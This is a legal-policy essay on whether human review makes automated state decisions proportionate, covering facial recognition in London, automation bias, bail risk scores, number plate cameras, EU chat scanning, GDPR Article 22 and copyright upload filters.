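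Whether a second reviewer helps therefore depends on who prevails when the two disagree. If two careful officials judge the 5,090 flags independently and both must agree before anyone acts, 73 real targets and about 13 false positives remain, so 85 percent of the remaining flags are right. If either can act alone, 89 real targets and 488 false positives remain, so only 15 percent are right, which is worse than with one careful official. The EU's AI Act takes the first approach by requiring two people to confirm a biometric match. These figures assume independent judgments, though, and a second official who sees the first one's verdict may simply follow it.

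More time would not have prevented every error. In Soho, one officer studied a match and decided it was wrong because of an apparent difference in age. A colleague had already left the van and stopped the man, and it was the only match that day that officers confirmed as correct. In its ruling on the cameras in South Wales, the UK Court of Appeal noted with good reason that people also make mistakes.

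The officers also could not detect every kind of error, because comparing two photographs does not show whether a record is out of date. At least two of the eight correct matches rested on outdated records, and one of the people concerned was no longer wanted.

### Better software, similar reviewers

Facial recognition in London now makes far fewer mistakes than it did in the trials. The rows in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) add up to 2,435 alerts between January and 7 September 2026, of which the force confirmed 13 as false. It counts another 38 unconfirmed alerts as true and none as false, which is generous. Even if all 38 were wrong, only about 2 percent of the alerts would be false, compared with 14 of the 22 matches that officers checked in the trials.

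The human check explains little of why errors are rare. BBC News reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* that the system falsely flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025, eight of them black. Officers did not stop four of the ten, and nobody was arrested after a false alert. If officers stopped the other six, they acted on roughly the same share of false alerts as officers did in the trials, though ten cases are too few to conclude much.

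The software itself raised fewer false alerts. One reason is probably a setting. The software gives each match a similarity score, and an alert goes out only above a threshold, which was 0.55 in the trials and is now 0.64. No wrong match in the Soho and Romford tests scored above 0.61, so a threshold of 0.64 would have removed all of them, something the officers did not manage. It would also have removed five of the eight right matches. (Scores from the old software may not be comparable with today's.)

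In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the commissioner says that scans of more than three million faces in a year produced 12 false alerts. At that rate, a million travellers would produce four false positives instead of 5,000. No reviewer in any of these studies achieves a comparable improvement. But the published figures don't show how many wanted people the system missed.

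As false alerts become rare, more of the officers' work is deciding what to do about true ones. In Tooting on 26 March 2026, all 15 alerts were correct, yet officers made two arrests and took no action in 12 cases. The record does not include their reasons. Deciding that a correctly identified person need not be arrested is a different job from catching errors, and it may matter more for proportionality.

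### Deference and prejudice

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. People may follow wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and similar documents on human oversight. He found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and that most of the research suggests it does not. People tend to reject accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Explaining how the software reached its result can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

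He also reports that in simulated court cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. This should worry a court that relies on an official to balance a machine's risk estimate against a person's interests, because the estimate may lead the official to favor risk before the balancing begins.

Automation bias does not always appear. In Dutch experiments, participants judged a teacher using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence, and they deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from software or from a person. Critics of the CJEU's passenger ruling feared this kind of selective adherence. The pattern did not appear in a later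 round with Dutch civil servants, possibly because a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made them more careful.

Selective adherence would be hard to detect in an agency's statistics. If a minority is small, reviewers could reject 95 percent of false positives overall but only 60 percent of those involving that minority. The agency would have to compare rejection rates group by group to see the difference.

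### Judges who overrule the software

American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial often see a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on such tools. They found that judges often override the scores, which have at most a modest effect on their decisions, and found no evidence that judges rely on them too heavily. One study found that the scores' influence declined over time.

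The best evidence comes from the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received a score and a recommendation in some cases but not in others, and they followed the recommendation 70 percent of the time. The two groups of cases did not differ significantly in how often judges released people who went on to reoffend or detained people who would not have.

A 2025 analysis of the same trial, also described in the review, compared the judges with the software on its own. The software made more mistakes and was harsher, because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have reoffended. Letting the software decide alone in that court would have restricted more liberty for no good reason. In an earlier study, simulations with a more advanced model had the opposite result. Judges who followed that model could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42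 percent without any rise in crime. Because the two studies tested different software, neither result supports a general claim about people and machines.

Overrides can also do harm. Green cites studies from several US jurisdictions in which judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and others in which they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges in 2025 and found that some did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. Those judges seemed to make good use of details the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges gave weight to things that predicted little, such as an address in another state.

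Much of this harm arises because a judge can overrule the software in either direction. Most human checks that European courts require work in only one direction. An official who examines a passenger match can clear the passenger but cannot flag someone the software did not flag. A careless or prejudiced official may clear some people more readily than others, but cannot add a false positive. The evidence on American judges is therefore a weak argument against a check that can only clear people. It is much more relevant to proposals to have an official decide each case afresh.

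### People and software together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 laboratory experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = −0.23). It did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

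In October 2026 the same researchers published a much larger update, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second comparison rests on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI on its own. Results varied a great deal between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 at each step.

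The second comparison is the important one for the proportionality test, because a state that already uses software will ask what a reviewer adds to it, not how a reviewed system compares with officials working unaided. Where the software is better than people at the task, these averages suggest that a reviewer may make the overall result worse.

That does not settle the matter, because the experiments measure performance on the task as a whole, while a constitutional court cares especially about people whose rights are wrongly restricted. The careful official in the example misses nine more targets than the software alone. If the police counted one missed target as being as bad as 600 wrong stops, the official would have made the system worse in their view, because nine times 600 is 5,400, which is more than the 4,750 people the official spared. A court might well weigh those errors differently.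 The experiments are also not specific to screening, and the 2026 update excludes those with simple predictive models.

### What reviewers need

Some reviewers do catch errors. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, in the United States, see a risk score for each family when they decide which reports of neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined their decisions when the score was wrong, and Green, who is otherwise sceptical, accepts that they overrode many of the errors. The police also dismissed almost all the alarms in the German trial of behaviour-recognition cameras.

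The Allegheny staff had other information about the family to compare with the score, while London's officers had only two photographs. An official who has only the information the software used can notice an obvious mistake, such as a match between a man and a woman, but is unlikely to find a subtler one. A reviewer therefore needs facts that the software did not use. The 2026 meta-analysis offers tentative support for this, since combinations of people and AI did better when each had different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove cause and effect.

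The time available for checking also matters, since earlier research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* links time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance on software. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of an official who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which means reading 21 pages a minute. Even with full authority to change every decision, that official could change hardly any in practice.

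Officials also need authority they can use in practice. The AEPD warns of organisations that limit how many results an official may dispute or make life difficult for those who do. An agency that has spent a lot of money on a system may discourage doubts without issuing an order. Accountability can help, because people who expect to answer for their decisions show less automation bias. That may partly explain why judges, who decide in public, defer less than police officers in a van.

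A small number of cases leaves more time for each, but reviewers can get bored and then have to act suddenly. At the second London test, the software raised a single alert in ten hours. Fussey and Murray describe how the alert turned boredom into sudden activity. The officers believed it, but it was wrong. Where wrong flags are common, reviewers may learn to reject everything. An official who rejected all 5,090 flags in the example would be right 98 percent of the time but would make the system useless.

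### If the check does not work

*Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) criticises the CJEU for overlooking automation bias in its passenger ruling. The evidence above supports this criticism. A state that relies on hurried officials is in effect relying on the software alone, and in the example more than 98 percent of the software's flags are wrong.

Software that finds 90 of 100 targets might still pass the suitability step. But the state could not claim that review reduces the burden on innocent people, and would have to justify some 4,750 wrongful restrictions at the balancing step. Courts should therefore ask what share of correct flags reviewers keep and what share of wrong ones they let through. The example of the hurried official shows that a count of overrides is not enough.

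An agency could get both figures by mixing test cases into the ordinary work without telling reviewers which cases are tests. For facial recognition, it could put volunteers on the watchlist and have them walk past the cameras, as Fussey and Murray say a trial in Berlin did. Green would require evidence that oversight works before an agency adopts a system, followed by public review and approval.

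He also argues that if policymakers do not trust an algorithm without many overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This is sensible for software that recommends a decision such as detention, but too strict for software that only narrows a crowd to a list for officials to examine. The careful official rejects more than 90 percent of the flags, and the system still finds 81 people whom the police would otherwise struggle to find.

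At the necessity step, a state could give reviewers no time and then argue that a human check is not a milder alternative because review makes no difference. Courts can prevent this by comparing the system with a check that the state could reasonably organise. At ten minutes per flag, checking the 5,090 flags would take one official about 850 hours, or 24 weeks. That is a small expense for an agency that screens a million travellers, so acting on the flags without a proper check would be hard to defend.

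Facial recognition on a busy street is different because the person will be gone in a few seconds, and more funding can't give the official more time. The milder alternative is more likely to be a stricter threshold or a shorter watchlist than a better reviewer. But a stricter threshold also misses more wanted people. In Soho and Romford, it would have lost the police five of their eight correct matches, so they could argue that it was not equally effective. A court would then have to consider, at the balancing step, the 14 people they wrongly stopped.

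## Can leaving people out make an intrusion smaller?

Automated decisions may sometimes be less intrusive than human review, although people who invoke the necessity step against automation usually assume the opposite. A reviewer who saves an innocent traveller from a wrongful stop has to look at the traveller's data to do it. Software that checks the data without keeping it may intrude less on privacy than an official who reads it, and software that makes fewer mistakes may restrict fewer people. Where either is true and the automated measure works equally well, the necessity step counts against involving a person.

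### Cameras that forget

German police use roadside cameras that read the number plates of passing cars and compare them with a list of wanted vehicles. Most cars are not on the list, and the software deletes their plate numbers almost at once.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court first ruled on such cameras in March 2008. According to its press release, *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008), a scan did not interfere with a driver's rights if the software compared the plate promptly, found nothing and deleted it immediately and untraceably. An interference began only when the police kept a plate. A scan that found nothing and left no trace therefore needed no justification and did not have to be proportionate. The court still struck down both states' laws, because they did not define what the searches were for and allowed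 scanning without any particular cause.

The court gave up that view ten years later. A man with homes in Bavaria and Austria wanted the Bavarian police to stop scanning his plates. For each match, an officer compared the photographed plate on a screen with the one on the list and deleted the record if the software had misread it. The Federal Administrative Court had held that even a false match did not interfere with his rights, because the officer looked at it only to correct the software's mistake.

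In *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), the Federal Constitutional Court held by five votes to two that the police interfere with the rights of every driver they scan. It reasoned that the police deliberately collect the plates of all passing cars, because a search of this kind works only if it covers people who turn out not to be wanted. Drivers may also continue undisturbed only because the records contain nothing against them, and the court thought that this check restricts their freedom even if they never notice it. In its view, people in a free society should not have to prove to the state that they are law-abiding in order to move around. The use of a machine did not change the court's conclusion, since automation greatly expands what the police can do.

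The judges treated speed cameras differently because these cameras measure driving and photograph a car only after a violation. A machine can thus avoid interfering with most people's rights if it never identifies them, but deleting most people's data after identifying everyone is not enough.

Deletion still matters at the balancing step. The court said the interference weighs "significantly" less because the software deletes non-matches within seconds and nobody learns of them. But the scans were covert, affected people who had given no cause for suspicion and could make them feel watched, so the judges considered the interference weighty overall. They upheld most of the Bavarian law but required that the scans protect important interests and that the police document their grounds for using the cameras.

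This supports a modest version of the privacy argument, since a record that nobody reads is less intrusive than one that somebody reads. But the court never compared the cameras with officers checking plates by eye. It dealt with necessity in two sentences and found no sign of a milder measure that would work equally well. The Bavarian scheme also shows that a human check need not intrude much on privacy, because the officer saw a picture of a number plate that any passer-by could have seen.

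### Is a machine's look milder than a person's?

Janjeva and colleagues wrote a framework for British police and intelligence agencies that covers the intrusiveness of automated analysis. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they put this question to 14 people who work with such powers in government, law enforcement and private legal practice, using interviews and focus groups. They also asked participants to judge necessity and proportionality in three invented scenarios, as an official would.

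The participants disagreed. One government lawyer thought it important that software can select data without any person becoming aware of its contents in the early stages. A police lawyer said that if the law would not let a person do something, it should not let a computer do it either. Where the law would allow it, the lawyer thought a computer was "perhaps" less intrusive. Others hold that the intrusion lies in collecting, storing and processing the data, regardless of who or what does the processing. Janjeva et al. leave the question open. Their sample was small, and they acknowledge that it included few academics or people without experience in such work.

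Their framework groups its questions under six factors: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. In the framework, human inspection is both a safeguard and a source of intrusion. Agencies should ask when somebody looks at the results, whether filtered data feeds another decision or system before then, and whether staff could realistically inspect everything they are supposed to. They should also ask how the software's uncertainty affects the amount and sensitivity of the data that people have to read.

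When software is less certain, people usually have more to inspect, so better accuracy also protects privacy. But the graphs of this relationship start above zero, because the researchers assume that people will inspect some results even when the software has no uncertainty. The framework helps an agency reduce human reading but gives no reason to end it.

Automation also makes it practical for the state to check everybody. Suppose officers at a roadside can check 300 plates an hour against a list, while a camera can check 5,000. The camera intrudes less on each driver but checks 4,700 more of them an hour. In the *Bridges* case on facial recognition, the UK Court of Appeal held that a negligible impact on one person does not become weightier because others experience it too, and that the balancing is "not a question of simple multiplication". The German court did treat the number of people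 affected as a reason against the Bavarian cameras, and in its 2023 ruling on police data analysis it likewise treated the volume of data as part of the severity of the intrusion.

The German approach suits the necessity step better, because that step compares whole measures. A camera that replaces officers at the same checkpoint for the same hours is plausibly the milder measure. A camera at every junction does something officers never did, and a state can't justify it by pointing out how little each scan reveals. Participants in the British study rarely or never raised this problem of scale. Janjeva et al. nevertheless recommend that agencies monitor the cumulative intrusion from systems that feed into one another.

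Deletion does even less to reduce chilling effects, which arise when people avoid lawful activities because they think somebody may be watching. People cannot see whether software has deleted their data. The philosophical article *The teleological account of proportional surveillance* (Thomsen, 2019) quotes two scholars' lists of the harms of surveillance, both of which include chilling effects. Thomsen finds the lists ad hoc and proposes to separate the harm of the act of surveillance, the harm of the information it yields and the harm of the responses to it. Leaving out the human reader mainly reduces the harm that comes from somebody knowing the information. People may still feel watched, and a wrong result that automatically triggers a measure does more damage than one that an official discards. Neither list includes a measure of how large chilling effects are, so their weight in a particular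 case remains a matter of judgement.

### When software flags a private message

Scanning private messages is a harder test, because the data is far more sensitive than a number plate and the aim, protecting children from sexual abuse, is among the most important a restriction can have. In July 2026 the EU again allowed messaging and webmail companies to scan for such abuse voluntarily, after an earlier permission lapsed in April, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026). The new permission runs until April 2028. End-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

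The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) accepts that scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, even though companies do it rather than the state. It also adopts much of the privacy argument, saying that companies should use the least intrusive technology available and that this technology should not be able to work out the substance of a conversation. Companies should also delete the data immediately if they find nothing suspicious.

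The difficulty begins when the software finds something. To detect known images, it computes a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that specialist organisations have already verified. People have therefore seen the original image, but a match can lead to a report without anyone looking again. To detect new images and attempts to groom a child, companies use classifiers and AI that look for suspicious patterns, and no one has verified the material beforehand. Patrick Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the scheme, published a draft before a vote in the European Parliament. It barred companies from reporting such material "without prior human confirmation".

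That check exposes innocent people's messages to strangers. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, more than 600 scientists warned in a December 2026 open letter that nobody can currently build a reliable detector for new material with an error rate below a few percent. If a service scanned a million private messages a day and wrongly flagged 2 percent, staff would see 20,000 innocent messages a day, perhaps including a photo of a rash that a parent sent to a doctor. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours.

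If no moderator checked the flagged messages, the company would report all 20,000 to the authorities, and a police officer would read them as possible evidence of child abuse. For a user whom the software has flagged wrongly, it is less intrusive for a moderator to glance at the photo and discard the report. The privacy argument therefore holds only for the 980,000 messages that the software lets through.

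A company could avoid both readers by having the software only block suspicious images. That would intrude less on privacy, but it would block innocent photos and not identify offenders or the children they abuse. Since it would not serve the aim equally well, the necessity step would not require it.

The European Parliament favours another milder measure, in which a human decision comes first. Companies would scan only the messages of suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. The member states worry that companies would then find less abuse material than they do now, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, a report in the German outlet netzpolitik.org. A policy officer at the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against such material, also thinks the limit would be a mistake given the scale of the problem. If they are right, targeted scanning is milder but less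 effective, and the dispute moves to the balancing step. Talks in September ended without agreement on this point, and negotiators were due to meet again on 8 December.

The EU's data protection authorities warned in 2022 that general access to the content of communications may affect the essence of the right to privacy, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. EU law does not allow a state to balance away the essence of a right, so if they are correct, the analysis would end there, however quickly the software discards the messages. The scientists make a similar point about scanning messages on a phone before it encrypts them. They compare it to a camera in every living room that forwards footage whenever it detects a domestic dispute, and most families would object to such a camera even if it never forwarded anything.

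### Fewer people in jail

Accuracy is a more direct reason to leave people out. If software can protect the public equally well while restricting fewer people, the human decision is the harsher measure, and someone a judge has locked up could argue that the judge's decision was unnecessary. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, argues that AI in the courts need only outperform human judges, not be perfect, and that states may have a duty to adopt it once it does.

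His main evidence is a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of pretrial release decisions in New York City. They trained a model on records from a dataset of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, using the criminal record, the current charge and other facts available to the judge. They then used more than 100,000 other cases to test its predictions of who would miss court or be rearrested.

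In simulations, the model could have cut the number of people in jail by 18.5 to 41.9 percent without any increase in crime, or cut crime by 14.4 to 24.7 percent with the same number in jail. It could also have reduced crime while narrowing racial disparities. The results were similar in national data.

Only the first of these options supports an argument from necessity, which requires that a milder restriction achieve the same public gain. A city that used the model to prevent more crime with just as many people in jail would make its system more effective but not milder. The software leaves that choice to politicians, which Winter considers an advantage because it makes the trade-off between jail and crime visible.

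The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed the judges' poorer results to the excessive weight they gave the current charge. They treated high-risk defendants as low-risk if the charge was minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk if it was serious. Showing judges the prediction so that they can correct themselves is an even simpler measure, but it hasn't worked reliably. In the first randomised trial, described in the 2026 review of court decision aids, judges who received a score did not make significantly fewer mistakes, and the software alone would have been harsher than they were.

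### From a simulation to a courtroom

The trial tested different software, so it does not refute Kleinberg's results, but a state cannot simply borrow them for its own system either.

Past records also cannot show, however many there are, what jailed defendants would have done if released. They show only whether released defendants came back to court. Researchers have to estimate the rest, and the estimate may be wrong if judges jailed people for reasons that never reached the file, such as a threat in the courtroom. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, since it depends on whom the police arrest. And a simulation assumes that the court follows the model, but judges often overrule such tools.

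Even a perfect estimate would leave a problem, because the software and the judges would not jail the same people. Suppose judges jail 250 of 1,000 defendants, the software would prevent as much crime by jailing 180, and 130 people would be jailed either way. The software then frees 120 people whom the judges would have jailed, but it is the harsher measure for the 50 it jails whom they would have released. A court reviewing a general law can reasonably compare 180 with 250, but if one of those 50 challenges their own detention, the comparison does not show why the state had to jail them.

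A state could avoid creating those 50 cases by letting the software release people but not detain them. Judges would decide whom to jail, and anyone the software rated as low-risk would go free. That would leave 130 people in jail, and no one facing jail would be worse off than under judges alone. Similarly, the EU's travel authorisation system may approve an application by itself, but only an official may refuse one. Release-only software would also fit constitutions, such as Germany's, that require a judge to authorise imprisonment. But the software's results in the example depended partly on detaining the 50 people whom judges had released. Crime would probably rise without those detentions, and the state could reply that the milder system was no longer equally effective.

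## Is it enough that a person can step in afterwards?

When software can only release people, a judge still makes every decision to jail someone. Many laws instead let software impose the restriction, and a person examines the case only if somebody objects. This later review meets the demand that a person be involved at some point. Whether it makes the restriction proportionate depends on what happens to people in the meantime and whether they ever complain.

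### What Article 22 bans and what it permits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU reads this as a prohibition, so an organisation that takes such a decision when no exception applies breaks the law even if nobody invokes the right.

Under the exceptions for explicit consent and for decisions necessary for a contract, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their own view and contest the decision. The exception that matters most for constitutional rights covers decisions that EU or national law authorises. For these, the article requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect people. Human intervention is mentioned in the preamble, which is not binding by itself, but the CJEU has since relied on the preamble to include it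 among the measures such a law must contain. The separate directive for police and prosecutors explicitly requires any law that lets them take fully automated decisions to give people at least a right to human intervention.

A state can therefore comply with Article 22 by passing a statute, letting software decide and providing an official on request. But the article is ordinary legislation, and a restriction that satisfies it must still pass the proportionality test under the Charter.

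### When a score is already the decision

The right to human intervention is of little use if nobody can say which organisation took the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. It told her the score and, in outline, how it calculates scores. It kept the factors and their weights secret and said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, take the decisions.

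In *SCHUFA* (2023) the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost every case where the score was poor. The CJEU was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to give an explanation to the woman who was refused a loan, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

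The same reasoning applies to public authorities that act on somebody else's score. In December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to software that the public employment service wanted to use to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Counsellors would have made the final decision, and the service had instructed them not to adopt the result unquestioningly. The court did not think the instructions settled the matter, and sent the case back for a finding on whether the software's result would be decisive.

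"Draws strongly" is vague, though. The American judges in the randomised trial of risk scores followed the software's recommendation 70 percent of the time, and it is unclear whether the CJEU would find that strong enough. The ruling also interprets the GDPR and does not apply the proportionality test, so it clarifies when people have a right to later review but not whether that review is sufficient.

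### An explanation that people can use

Nobody can contest a result without some idea of what produced it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a risk. The credit agency invoked trade secrecy when she asked for the reasons.

The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because few people could understand them. The Court suggested that an agency could say how far different data would have changed the result, for example by telling an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or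 the court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right. National law may not rule out access in advance.

This kind of explanation gives the person something definite to dispute, such as the date she moved. But many different changes might have reversed the result, and the agency chooses which one to mention. If her postcode also counted against her, an explanation that mentioned only the length of her tenancy would be true but would leave out the more objectionable factor.

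### Britain's new rule and the EU's proposal

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ban on solely automated decisions now applies mainly to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Organisations may otherwise automate significant decisions without a law authorising the automation. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may define by regulation what that means. Later review is now the ordinary protection in Britain, whereas in EU law it is a safeguard attached to exceptions to the ban.

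In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's own rule, Article 22, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The article would have stated when organisations may take fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also have allowed an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

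A case about Uber drivers shows what the second change would do. Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud, and in 2023 a Dutch appeal court found that for three of them Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber could not show that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to the case in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a report on the study, they concluded that Uber could have argued more easily that it needed automated fraud detection to perform its contracts with the drivers.

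The member states have resisted part of this. A compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, restores the right "not to be subject" to such decisions. But its preamble still says that an organisation may automate a decision that a person could also take, and that an organisation with several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive. That would be an odd version of the necessity step, since it compares software only with other software and not with a decision by a person. This part of the preamble applies to contracts, however, so a government could not rely on it to defend a restriction of constitutional rights.

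The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February, and negotiations between the two will start only after that. The campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package for its *Ranking* of members of the Parliament, so the outcome is open. Article 22 applies unchanged in the meantime.

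### Filters that block before anyone looks

The CJEU considered in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) whether the Charter allows a machine to block content first and a person to review the decision later. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes platforms such as YouTube liable for works that users upload without permission. Platforms can avoid liability if, among other things, they make best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified to them. Poland argued that this forces platforms to filter all uploads before they appear, and asked the Court to annul the provision for breaching freedom of expression.

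The Court agreed that the directive requires prior checks and that large platforms can carry them out only with automatic filters. Neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative at the hearing. The Court therefore found an interference with freedom of expression and attributed it to the EU legislature, even though private companies run the filters.

It then went through the proportionality test. Removing works only after a rights holder complains would restrict expression less, but the Court held that it would not protect copyright as well, so the filters passed the necessity step. At the balancing step it relied on several limits in the directive:

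- Platforms' measures must not prevent lawful uploads. A filter that cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful content would violate freedom of expression.
- Users must be able to rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, parody and similar uses.
- A platform has to act only on works about which rights holders have supplied the necessary information.
- A platform cannot have to block content if it would need to make its own assessment to find out whether the content is unlawful.
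- Users can complain, and a person must review the complaint without undue delay. They can also go to an out-of-court body and to the courts.

Human review is on the list, but the Court treated it as an addition to the limits on what the filter may block. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, had said that a right to complain is not enough on its own, so a platform could not block every video containing a recognised song and leave the makers of parodies to ask for their videos back.

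This reconciles the ruling with the French file-sharing case, in which the same Court said that balancing needs a natural person. A filter may block a complete copy of a film because there is nothing to balance. It can also recognise the melody in a parody, but deciding whether the video is a parody takes an assessment, and the directive does not oblige platforms to leave that assessment to software. Better software would make the first limit easier to meet, since it would mistake fewer lawful uploads for unlawful ones. It would not obviously relax the limit on independent assessments, because that limit depends on the kind of judgement involved.

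Germany's law implementing the directive protects users while they wait for a decision. If an upload uses less than half of a work, combines it with other material and takes at most 15 seconds of film or music, it normally goes online even though the software recognises it. The rights holder then has to complain, and an impartial person must decide within a week. Software still sorts the uploads, but because the upload normally stays up until the decision, the delay burdens the rights holder.

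The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, extends the right to complain to other kinds of content moderation. Platforms must give reasons for removing content or suspending an account, and must say whether they used automated means. Users then have at least six months to complain for free. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A supervisor need not study each complaint, however, so this requirement is weaker than it sounds. Small companies are exempt.

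### How many errors a complaint procedure corrects

A later reviewer has one advantage over an official who checks the software's results beforehand, because a person who complains can supply facts that the software did not have. But most people may never complain.

Suppose an agency takes 100,000 automated decisions and 2 percent are wrong, which affects 2,000 people. If 90 percent of them notice, a fifth of those complain, and reviewers correct three quarters of the justified complaints, the result is

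2,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 270 corrections.

The other 1,730 errors remain uncorrected. Perfect reviewers would raise corrections only to 360, whereas doubling the share of people who complain would raise them to 540. An agency in this position should spend money on a simpler complaint form before spending it on better reviewers. It can also treat each successful complaint as a sign that other people have the same problem, and look for those people itself.

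According to YouTube's first copyright transparency report, its Content ID system made about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021 that a video contained somebody's work. Most of these claims redirected advertising revenue and did not block the video. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million, or 0.5 percent, and won 60 percent of those disputes. Perhaps nearly all the undisputed claims were right, or perhaps millions of people didn't think a dispute was worth the trouble. We can't tell which from the figures.

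The volume of claims explains why no person reviews them first. At two minutes each, 722 million claims would take about 24 million hours, or the full-time work of some 27,000 people for half a year. A platform can therefore plausibly argue that prior review is not a realistic alternative. A state that wants to arrest or deport people cannot make this argument, because it handles far fewer cases and its officials already spend hours on each one.

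### When a later review can suffice

Human review after a decision can make up for the lack of review beforehand if the harm can be undone, the person learns of the decision, the review is fast enough and the person can realistically complain. Meeting one of these conditions well doesn't always make up for failing another. A quick procedure doesn't help someone who never learns of the decision, nor does a free and simple one help someone whose loss is permanent.

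| Measure | Can review undo the harm? | Does the person learn of it? | How fast must review be? | Is complaining feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked holiday video | Almost entirely | Yes | A week will do | Yes, online and free |
| Blocked video of a protest just before an election | Only in part | Yes | Hours | Yes, but perhaps too late |
| Arrest | No, though the state can pay compensation | Yes | Hours | Yes, with a lawyer |
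| Deportation | Rarely | Yes | Before removal | Hard from abroad |
| Secret surveillance | No | Often never | Cannot start with the person | No |

The two videos show that the same software can need different safeguards. The European Court of Human Rights has called news "a perishable commodity", because even a short delay can take away its value. Delay can also matter when the decision is about money. An agency can repay, with interest, a housing benefit that it stopped by mistake. But if the review takes two months and the rent was due in the first, the tenant may already have lost the flat.

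A person who steps in after an arrest cannot undo the detention that has already happened. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to footage of a shoplifter, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the case, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000. Human review before an arrest does not guarantee a correct decision either. In this case, a detective had pursued the match and a security contractor had picked Williams out of a set of photographs before police arrested him.

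European human rights law allows a suspect to be arrested before seeing a judge, but the hearing must follow promptly. The Strasbourg court has held that four days and six hours is too long. However, the arresting officer must already have a reasonable suspicion. If a border gate locked a traveller in after a database match, no officer would have formed that suspicion, and a hearing before a judge the next day would not make up for its absence.

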